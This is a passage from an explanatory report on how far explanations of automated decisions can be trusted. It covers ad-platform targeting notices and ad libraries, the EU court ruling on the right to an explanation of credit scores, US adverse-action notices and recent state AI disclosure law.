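An auditor who distrusts the notices can check the ad libraries. Benzaamia and colleagues looked up the ads from their sample and checked whether each criterion in a user's notice also appeared in the library. Google's library lacked 46.5% of the criteria, and X's lacked 28.9%. Meta's percentage can be calculated from their counts, which also show which kinds of criteria were missing.

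| | Meta | Google | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads matched with a library entry | 580 | 189 | 1,458 |
| Criteria in users' notices | 1,598 | 441 | 3,713 |
| Missing from the library | 453 (28.3%) | 205 (46.5%) | 1,074 (28.9%) |
| Missing among interests, customer lists, similarity to customers and past contact with the advertiser | 453 of 453 (100%) | 74 of 121 (61%) | 1,070 of 1,213 (88%) |

Google has the worst overall figure, but 131 of its 205 missing criteria were the time of day, a harmless omission that occurred because its library has no field for it. Meta and X have better figures only because their libraries include nearly every age and location, the criteria an auditor least needs help with. Meta's library contains only age, gender and location, so it omitted every criterion based on a user's interests or past dealings with a company.

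The figure for X may be too high. X's library lists targeting terms without labels, so "computer games" could be an interest, a topic or a keyword. The researchers had to sort these terms by rules of thumb and may have misclassified some. But some entries differed from the notices in substance. One user's notice gave an interest in data centres as the reason, while the library listed laptop and desktop computers.

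The researchers could not find 170 of 351 Facebook ads or 39 of 438 Instagram ads in the library, although less than a year had passed since users saw them. They could not determine why the ads were missing.

They also bought a YouTube ad. They set only the compulsory location, France, and let Google's software optimise the audience. Google's library then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals, and attributed all three to the advertiser. Either Google's software had added the last two and the library wrongly attributed the platform's choices to the customer, or nobody had used them and the entry was wrong. This was one campaign on one platform, but the result resembles the Facebook notices of 2018, which suggested locations that no advertiser had set. The researchers could not repeat the test on X because their application to advertise was under review for months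 and was not approved during the study.

All three libraries attribute every criterion to the advertiser. An auditor who suspects that a job ad reached mostly men therefore cannot tell from the library whether the employer asked for men or the platform's algorithm showed the ad to men because they were cheaper to reach.

### Meta's internal documents and the Commission's response

According to internal documents reported by Reuters in December 2025, Meta staff identified the keywords that Japanese regulators and others used to find scam ads in its Ad Library, ran the same searches, and deleted the suspicious results from the library and Meta's platforms. The stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that removing scam ads was not misleading, and that fewer of them in the library meant fewer on the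 platform.

The Ad Library discloses ads but doesn't explain why somebody saw one, so the documents aren't evidence about Meta's notices. They do show how a company can influence an audit without falsifying records. If staff remove the ads that regulators are likely to search for, the search results improve more than the platform as a whole.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, partly because of its ad library. This was the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark, an ad library that wasn't transparent enough and couldn't be accessed reliably, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine covers all three, so it doesn't show how seriously the Commission took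 the library alone. X had 90 working days to fix the library, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

On 15 July 2026 the EU announced that it had accepted X's proposed remedies for its breaches (Satellifacts, 2026, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

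In November 2026 the Commission also invited researchers, platforms and others to comment on future technical guidelines for ad libraries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). The guidelines could require shared labels for targeting criteria and a stable number for each ad, which would solve two of the problems that Benzaamia and colleagues ran into, but they wouldn't ensure that platforms' entries are true.

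In a newer case, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). This case does not concern the library or the notices. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to an Associated Press report cited by Bot Mutiny (*EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026).

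### Whether the platforms meant to mislead

Andreou and colleagues wrote that they did not believe Facebook was making its notices misleading on purpose, and their results fit that view. Somebody at Facebook must have written the rule that picked the most common trait, but a designer might have wanted to keep the notice short or avoid shocking users with an intimate detail next to an ad. The invented locations look like a default value that the software inserted when the advertiser left the field empty. Later notices could list several criteria, which would be surprising if Facebook had been determined to keep the old limit.

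At least one omission was deliberate. Facebook left data-broker traits off a separate page that showed users what it had inferred about them because, a company representative said, it had not collected the data itself. Users can disagree with that reason without accusing Facebook of deceit. It is harder to excuse Facebook for not telling users what kind of contact detail an advertiser had uploaded. Researchers pointed out this omission in 2018, and the information was still missing in 2025, so Meta has presumably known about the problem for years.

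Attributing everything to advertisers also benefits the platforms, because it directs blame for discriminatory targeting at their customers. But the practice could equally date from when advertisers did choose most of the criteria and the platforms built their ad libraries around the form advertisers used to order ads. YouTube's notices may also be uneven for an innocent reason, if the software that writes them can read only the search history that a user has agreed to save. Deciding between these explanations would require design documents or internal messages about the notices, like those Reuters obtained about the Ad Library. Without them, the evidence shows that the notices are incomplete and sometimes misleading, but not that the platforms intended to mislead.

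## Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the European right to an explanation

In the case behind the main European ruling on what an explanation must contain, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the EU's top court calls CK. The operator said her creditworthiness was insufficient, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

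CK asked how the assessment worked. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The agency disclosed little and called its algorithm a trade secret. Austria's data protection authority ordered it to disclose more, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that the agency had violated CK's rights. The court gave it two weeks to provide the information or explain properly why it couldn't.

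The agency provided nothing more. In January 2020 the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused CK's request to enforce it because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She appealed to Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which held that an enforcement office has no power to reconsider a final judgment. The court then had to write the enforcement order itself. Under Austrian law, such an order must state exactly what the agency has to do, and the 2019 ruling had not specified this.

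The agency's disclosures were also hard to reconcile with the refusal. It had told the authority and the Federal Administrative Court that CK's rating showed particularly high creditworthiness. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) accepts this and describes her score as good. The Vienna court thought the agency's information was very probably false, since the operator had drawn the opposite conclusion from the actual rating. That inference is reasonable but not proof, because the operator could have misread the score or applied an unusually strict threshold. Even if the information was false, the contradiction doesn't show that anyone at the agency falsified it on purpose.

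### A formula and a way to check it

The Vienna court asked a university professor what the agency would have to disclose for CK to follow her rating. The professor's report of February 2022 called for a formula that produces her actual score when someone enters her data. For each factor, the agency would also have to state how many points she received, the lowest and highest number possible, and where the neighbouring bands begin. With invented figures and a pass mark of 50, the result might look like this:

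| Factor | CK's data | Points | Neighbouring bands | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late bills | One | 30 | Two: 20; none: 40 | 0–40 |
| Age | 29 | 8 | 18–24: 4; 30–39: 12 | 4–16 |
| Home district | Class C | 6 | Class D: 0; class B: 12 | 0–18 |
| Total | | 44 | | |

CK could see that she would have got the contract with no late bills (54 points) or an address in a class B district (50), but not if she had been a year older (48). She could then dispute the late bill if it was an error, or object to the use of her address. The table is this informative because each factor adds a fixed number of points. If the factors interacted, changing two at once could produce a score that can't be predicted from the table.

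A false table could look as convincing as a true one, so the professor added a test. The agency would list the people it had scored with the same formula in the six months before and after it scored CK, and extend the period if there were fewer than 100. It would then document all 100 calculations, or let the court pick at least 25, and explain every score that didn't match the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems. The agency would also have to name the customer who had ordered each score, so that the court could compare the list with records the agency didn't control.

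Even a random sample of 25 people would be useful. If the stated formula gave the wrong score for 5% of people, the sample would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of including at least one of them. A sample of 100 would have a chance of over 99%. The test would not catch a formula that replaced the real factor with another that always gave the same points, since every score would still match.

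The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts. One of the Vienna court's questions was whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can check that it is true.

### What the Court of Justice required

Legal scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The phrase appears in recital 71, but recitals guide how a law is interpreted and aren't binding on their own. The binding Article 22 lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express one's view and contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore guaranteed only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights. State, Bringas Colmenarejo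 and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, also treat an explanation as a precondition for contesting a decision. They note that France and Hungary avoided the uncertainty by writing the right into national law.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the supporters of the right. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it.

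In a passage of the judgment quoted by Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Court holds that sending an applicant a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The bank's complete formula with 400 weights would therefore fail. A clear letter attributing the decision to an applicant's debts would also fail if her postcode had actually lowered her score, because the bank would not be describing what it had applied. The Court's test is stricter in this respect than the draft ISO/IEC definition, which allows a justification that played no part in the decision.

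The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped to popularise in the same year that they denied there was a general right to an explanation. In the invented example, a letter that told CK only about the late bill would be true, but it would hide the fact that her address also lowered her score. It is therefore doubtful that one counterfactual meets the broader duty to show which data the agency used and how, and the Court said only that the idea "could in particular be appropriate".

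Companies can no longer decide for themselves that a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation. If an agency believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had given trade secrets even more protection under the data protection law that preceded the GDPR. In 2014 it protected an agency's scoring formula, the weights of its elements and the choice of comparison groups (Blasek, 2025).

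The press release doesn't mention the professor's comparison of 100 scores or any similar test. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but CK would still need help from an authority or court to find out whether hers was false.

### When a score counts as a decision

Credit agencies could also avoid explaining their scores by denying that they made decisions. Blasek describes how this worked in Germany. A bank refused a customer because of a score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, but could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA could explain the score, but argued that it owed the customer only general information because the bank had made the decision. The customer was left without a reason, even though neither company had to say anything false.

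The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* concerned a score that SCHUFA calculated and a third party relied on heavily. The Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the third party's action depends decisively on that score. The agency then owes the explanation, even though the third party issues the refusal.

Within days of the ruling, Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that it remained unclear how to prove that a score was decisive. A lender that wants to keep the agency's score outside the rule can have an employee approve each refusal and say that the employee also considered other things. The applicant has no easy way to find out whether the employee ever departed from the score.

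### Austria after the judgment

On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the judgment in CK's case, the Datenschutzbehörde wrote to the trade association for Austrian credit agencies. It said it now expected explanations to meet a high standard. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the person's individual case.

The authority also warned that it could fine companies for incomplete answers. It need not prove that a company knew it was breaking the law, as long as the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. The management need not have known about the conduct. The authority can therefore punish a vague explanation for what it leaves out, without having to prove deliberate deception.

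The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) later ruled on a complaint about a credit score that an energy supplier had used for a household contract. The complainant, represented by the privacy organisation noyb, had not received the required information about the logic behind the score. The authority ordered a full explanation within four weeks.

A company can't end a case before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, just by sending a fuller explanation. In a December 2025 case, a company sent one during the proceedings and argued that this had settled the dispute. The authority that had brought the appeal replied that the new explanation was still incomplete. The court refused to drop the appeal because it could not know whether the dispute was over without first deciding what the law required (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2025).

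But the same ruling rejected the view that people can demand an explanation whenever a score might have affected them. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) applied this to a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The Datenschutzbehörde had ordered the agency to explain, and a lower court had dismissed the agency's appeal because it considered the possibility of such a refusal sufficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about the man, or what effect it had on him.

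The court's reading fits the wording of the GDPR, which ties the right to an automated decision. Without that limit, agencies would owe individual explanations for scores that nobody had used. But the mail-order company, not the customer, has the records that show whether the score was decisive. A customer may not notice a refusal if the website simply offers him fewer ways to pay. The man first asked for his data in April 2021, and five years later the courts still had not settled whether he was entitled to an explanation. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports another request to the Court of Justice about automated credit scoring, so the limits of the right may still change.

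### Three overlapping rights

EU law contains two rights to an explanation besides the one in the GDPR. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers and applies through national laws from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
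|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who owes the explanation | The company responsible for the processing, which can be the credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
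| Required content | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and intended consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The easiest way for a lender to avoid the GDPR's requirements is to have an employee sign the refusal. That doesn't work with the directive, which applies even if the assessment is only partly automated. The directive also makes the lender responsible for the explanation, so a lender that buys its scores will need enough information from the agency to explain them. But it wouldn't have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

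Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, where the directive takes its place. That is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but less so for phone and energy contracts, which the directive doesn't cover. If an employee at a phone company considered an AI-generated score along with other information, the GDPR might not apply either, and Article 86 could. The customer would first have to show that a company that only buys scores counts as a deployer of the scoring system.

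All three texts use adjectives such as "meaningful" and "clear" instead of specifying a method or a minimum number of reasons. That makes sense for laws that must cover both a points table and a neural network, but it leaves companies to propose what counts as clear.

### Whether a hollow explanation could comply

Official guidance on the GDPR shows how easily an explanation can sound adequate. The EU's data protection authorities give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant because of a credit score. According to State and colleagues, the lender in the guidance explains that the process helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it regularly tests its methods. Any lender could tell all its applicants the same thing. Under the guidance, the lender must also be able to explain the score and the rationale, but a company could copy the reassuring part and say little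 about the rest.

Current explanation methods do not solve the problem by themselves. State and colleagues showed academics and practitioners in AI and law several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP and contrastive explanations, which compare the applicant with similar people who got a different result. The researchers received nine valid questionnaires and conducted six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and discussed how the company's interests can differ from the applicant's. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

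Nine people are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and the researchers chose them for their expertise. But that expertise makes the complaints about readability more worrying, since most loan applicants know less about both AI and law. The experts tended to judge an explanation by whether it helped the applicant exercise her rights, which is close to the test the Court of Justice adopted.

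Górski fears that technical explanations will produce a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but applicants gain nothing. He gives the example of telling an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. A counterfactual might add that the bank would have approved her at 50. She would know what the model did, but not why the bank thinks it may treat her worse because of her age.

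He would require a justification for the refusal. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that can defend it. The justification would have to defend the refusal under legal, procedural and social norms. One such norm is in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A bank that marked an applicant down for her district would have to show how her district is a relevant financial circumstance.

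This would give applicants something to argue about, which a list of weights often doesn't. But a bank with something to hide would also prefer to give a justification, such as the letter citing debts when the refusal was based on the postcode. Górski's proposal avoids this problem only if the bank must also give a truthful technical explanation. He asks for both in his abstract, although elsewhere he describes justifiability as the superior standard. The Court requires companies to describe what they actually applied, which supports requiring both.

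Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to work out which technical methods could support compliance with the AI Act. They selected ten methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys, and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then weighted the properties according to what each article of the Act requires. These are some of the scores:

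| Method | Names only inputs that matter | Leaves out only inputs that don't matter | Covers the full rationale | Gives similar cases similar explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Judging by its scores, DiCE names inputs that do matter, but it can leave out others and may give different advice to two nearly identical applicants. None of the ten methods scored 5 for covering the full rationale.

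The scores are structured opinions rather than measurements. ChatGPT produced the initial estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They state that a high compliance score doesn't prove legal compliance. SHAP got 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although in earlier experiments it failed in most cases to reveal a model's hidden use of race. These findings are compatible because they define the property as resistance to manipulated inputs, whereas the developer in those experiments manipulated the model. For a refused applicant, the company that runs the model is the more likely source of manipulation.

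A defender of the current law can reply that hollow explanations are still illegal, because the Court requires an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. Generic reassurance fails because it doesn't address the person's case, a bare formula fails because the person can't understand it, and an invented reason fails because the company didn't apply it. On this view, the law needs better enforcement, not a new concept such as justifiability.

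The reply is right about empty or false explanations, but less so about true, selective ones. The judgment, as quoted by the Datenschutzbehörde, requires the company to explain its procedure concisely, using the "relevant" information. If a model uses 200 inputs, somebody has to decide which are relevant enough to mention, and the Court has not said how many reasons are enough. A company could name the ten inputs with the largest weights and omit a postcode ranked eleventh, or split the postcode's influence among several related inputs so that none of them makes the list.

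Enforcement also depends on somebody becoming suspicious. CK had good reason to be, because the agency said her creditworthiness was good after the operator had refused her for lacking it. If the agency had given a plausible reason for the refusal, such as a late bill, she might never have complained. The duty to show secret information to an authority wouldn't have helped, since it applies only when a company claims to have information to protect. An authority could still investigate on its own and run the professor's test on a random sample of scores, which would catch a false formula even if every applicant had believed the letter.

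## The reasons American lenders must give for refusing credit

In 1976, decades before machine-learning models began to approve loans, Congress began requiring American lenders to explain refusals. It added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, issues the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the duty is meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain a refusal, and to give applicants the reasons so they can correct mistakes or improve their credit.

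Lenders give their reasons in a letter called an adverse-action notice. They must also send one when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision. The lender can either state the reasons at once or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days.

### What counts as a specific reason

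The notice must be specific and give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The Austrian phone operator's answer to CK, that her creditworthiness was insufficient, would therefore be too vague for an American lender's notice.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. If a factor was a principal reason, the lender must name it even when its connection to repayment is unclear, as with "age of automobile". Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

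The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The CFPB's sample letter for scoring systems gives "type of occupation" as one of four reasons. An applicant who receives that letter doesn't learn which occupations score better, or how many points she lost because of hers.

Other instructions make it harder for a lender to use one part of its process to conceal another. If a scoring system refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If she passes the scoring but an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. A lender that buys a credit score from an agency must still give its own reasons, and can't just pass on the agency's list of factors that lowered the score. This largely prevents what once happened in Germany, when neither a bank nor the credit agency SCHUFA would explain a refusal.

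Lenders can design their own notices or use the forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The best-known form is a checklist of 23 reasons, including "Length of employment", "Bankruptcy" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", with a space for others. The checklist appeals to lenders because using it properly meets their duty to give reasons. But it reflects traditional lending, and none of the 23 reasons covers the applicant's education or where she shops. In its comments on the forms, the CFPB tells lenders to add any reason missing from the checklist. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" instead of ticking "insufficient credit references".

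### Two approved methods with opposite results

A lender with a points table has to decide which factors hurt an applicant most. Suppose she scores 20 of 60 points for the length of her credit history and 35 of 60 for credit use, the share of her available credit she has already borrowed. Applicants who only just pass average 30 for history and 55 for credit use. All applicants average 45 for each.

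| Compared with | Shortfall on history | Shortfall on credit use | Main reason | Named in the commentary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just pass | 30 − 20 = 10 | 55 − 35 = 20 | Credit use | Yes |
| All applicants | 45 − 20 = 25 | 45 − 35 = 10 | History | Yes |
| The maximum score | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 − 35 = 25 | History | No |

The averages can differ like this if many people who barely pass have short histories but low balances, while many applicants overall have long histories and large debts. The CFPB accepts either of the first two comparisons, or any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of one of them.

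Comparing her with the maximum happens to give the same main reason as comparing her with all applicants. A lender would need to show more than one such match, because the two methods can easily give different reasons. If full points for history require 25 years of borrowing, nearly every young applicant will be far below the maximum, and the lender will give most of them the same reason, whatever else is unusual about them.

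With only two factors, the lender could list both, so the choice of method matters more when there are more factors than reasons in the letter. Suppose the table also scores her income, time in her job and recent credit inquiries, and both methods put her 18, 15 and 12 points short on these. If the lender gives only four reasons, the first method leaves out her history and the second leaves out her credit use. The rule against omitting a principal reason doesn't settle which letter is right, because the lender can say the fifth factor wasn't a principal reason under its approved method.

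For this applicant, the comparison with people who just pass leads to better advice, because she can pay down her cards within months but needs years to lengthen her history. The lender doesn't have to tell her in either letter which comparison it used. The commentary also doesn't expressly require a lender to use the same method for everybody, though a lender that switched methods between applicants would have trouble explaining why.

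### Reasons from a machine-learning model

Both approved methods presuppose that each factor has its own score. With a points table, the lender calculates

contribution of factor j = s_j − s̄_j,

where s_j is the applicant's points for the factor and s̄_j is the average in the comparison group. For such a table this is also the factor's Shapley value, so a lender that uses SHAP with applicants who just passed as its reference data gets exactly the first row of the table above.

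In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of a large balance may depend on income, length of credit history and many other inputs, so the model has no separate score for credit use. A lender can still use SHAP or a similar method to estimate how much each input contributed to the refusal. The lender then typically merges related inputs, such as several measures of card debt, ranks the results and states the highest in words an applicant can understand.

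Each step gives the lender a choice that the commentary doesn't clearly settle. Merging measures can change the ranking. If four measures of card debt each lowered the score by 5 points and income lowered it by 12, income ranks first when the lender lists the measures separately, but card debt ranks first when the lender combines them into a total of 20. The translation can also lose information, since "credit use" could mean a high balance last month or a pattern over three years.

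The experiments on the Adult-Income data suggest that two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different letters. However, the experiments compared rankings of inputs, and a ranking can change without changing the letter. The applicant may read the same reasons if both methods put the same four inputs at the top but in a different order, or if the lender uses the same phrase for two different inputs.

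In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of these explanations, which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. The footnote didn't include a test or a required level of accuracy.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The main point of the 2022 circular was that a lender could not lawfully use an algorithm for credit decisions if the algorithm was too complex or opaque for the lender to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own methods.

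A second document, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with lenders that knew the reason but described it badly. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, the lender would probably break the law by writing "insufficient projected income", even if the lender believed her profession mattered because it predicted income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or the goods, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

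The shopping example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. A customer told only that the reason was "purchasing history" would not guess that using his card at a nightclub had counted against him.

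The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other guidance documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He also wrote that the CFPB would limit its enforcement to what statutes required, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". He criticised much of the old guidance for going beyond the law, but did not single out either circular.

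The circulars had never created legal duties of their own, so withdrawing them didn't end the duty to give accurate reasons. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models, but some of the more useful details appeared only in the circulars. Diane Thompson said in the National Consumer Law Center's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB’s Withdrawal* that companies could still face private lawsuits and that consumers' lawyers could still cite the old guidance for its reasoning.

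| Position in the circulars | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| A lender may not tick the closest reason on the form if it isn't the real one | Still in the CFPB's comments on the forms |
| A lender must name a principal factor even if its relevance isn't obvious | Still in the official commentary |
| "Insufficient projected income" probably misdescribes a refusal because of profession | Only in the 2023 circular |
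| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | Only in the 2023 circular |
| A lender must be able to validate its post-hoc explanations | Only in the 2022 circular |

A court could reach the same conclusions from the words "specific" and "accurately describe". But a lender that wants to give vague reasons can now more easily argue that they are legal, and has less cause to expect a federal investigation.

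### Wrong reasons at a student lender

States can also enforce the federal rules. Two months after the withdrawal, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan lender Earnest Operations over its use of AI models and other practices (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and made no admissions in the settlement.

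The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, which contains the allegations and the terms, describes how ordinary office software can produce inaccurate notices. When Earnest's employees refused an application by hand, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored applicants partly on educational data, such as the type of degree and the rank of the school, but some versions of the menu left out some of these factors, and many other reasons were missing at various times. When the real reason wasn't in the menu, the employee chose another one.

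Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes it produced no specific reason, and an employee with no insight into the underwriting model had to work out why that model had refused the application.

Until September 2017, one of the educational factors in Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was the cohort default rate, an official figure for how often a college's former students fail to repay their loans. The state alleges that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. Congress wanted lenders to give reasons in this kind of case, but an applicant who lost points because of her college could have received a letter that didn't mention it, and would then have had little reason to suspect that her college mattered.

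The allegations describe carelessness more clearly than gaming. If they are true, some employees knowingly chose a wrong reason, but the right one wasn't on the menu. The state alleges that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair or deceptive, which covers both deliberate and negligent conduct. Its investigators cite internal messages in which underwriters were unsure how to decide or discussed their own biases, but none in which anybody kept a reason off the menu to hide it. Such messages may still exist, because the parties settled before a trial and the document need not include everything the investigators found.

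Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and school rank. It must also adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting and can check the accuracy of each reason in every notice. The agreement doesn't define "interpretable", so it leaves open the old dispute over which models are simple enough. The duty to check each reason is more concrete. Earnest must keep the inputs and the model's prediction for every application. An examiner who also had the model could use these records to recalculate the reasons and compare them with the notice.

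### Colorado's new law

Colorado has a new disclosure law covering lending, as well as jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law that never took effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the law. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave its starting date as 1 January 2027.

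The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a company to explain a decision that went against someone if an automated system materially influenced it. Within 30 days, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

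The list of data could help applicants like Earnest's. An applicant who learns that the lender used information about her college can ask about it, even if the refusal letter gives her income as the reason. But the list doesn't show how much each item counted, and the lender can leave out trade secrets as long as it tells her that it has withheld something. In the EU, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to an authority or court.

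Colorado's statute does not require companies to give the principal reasons for a decision, but draft rules from the attorney general's department would. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026), companies would have to identify those reasons "with specificity", along with any personal data, inferences, scores or missing information that led to the decision. This would largely repeat the federal duty for lenders, but could be a big change for landlords and employers. A lender can use its federal notice to comply with Colorado's law only if the notice also contains what Colorado requires.

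The department published a revised draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that several provisions still went beyond the statute. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, because companies would otherwise see the rules only shortly before they had to comply. This complaint is reasonable for companies that have never had to send such notices, but weaker for lenders, which have had to give specific reasons for decades.

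Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a refused applicant cannot sue under it. For any action that begins before 2030, companies will first get 60 days' notice and a chance to correct the alleged violation, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. While companies adjust, the department plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw points out that it hasn't defined these words. A lender with an incomplete drop-down menu may therefore have time to fix it without a penalty. The department most wants to pursue lenders that chose misleading reasons on purpose, and to identify them it will need internal records of how they chose those reasons.

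## Language models that state reasons for their own decisions

Language models learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. They can produce a refusal and three specific, well-phrased reasons in a few seconds, so a lender that uses one doesn't need a drop-down menu. Methods such as SHAP at least calculate an explanation from the model's behaviour, by running it on altered applications, whereas a language model states its reasons without any such calculation.

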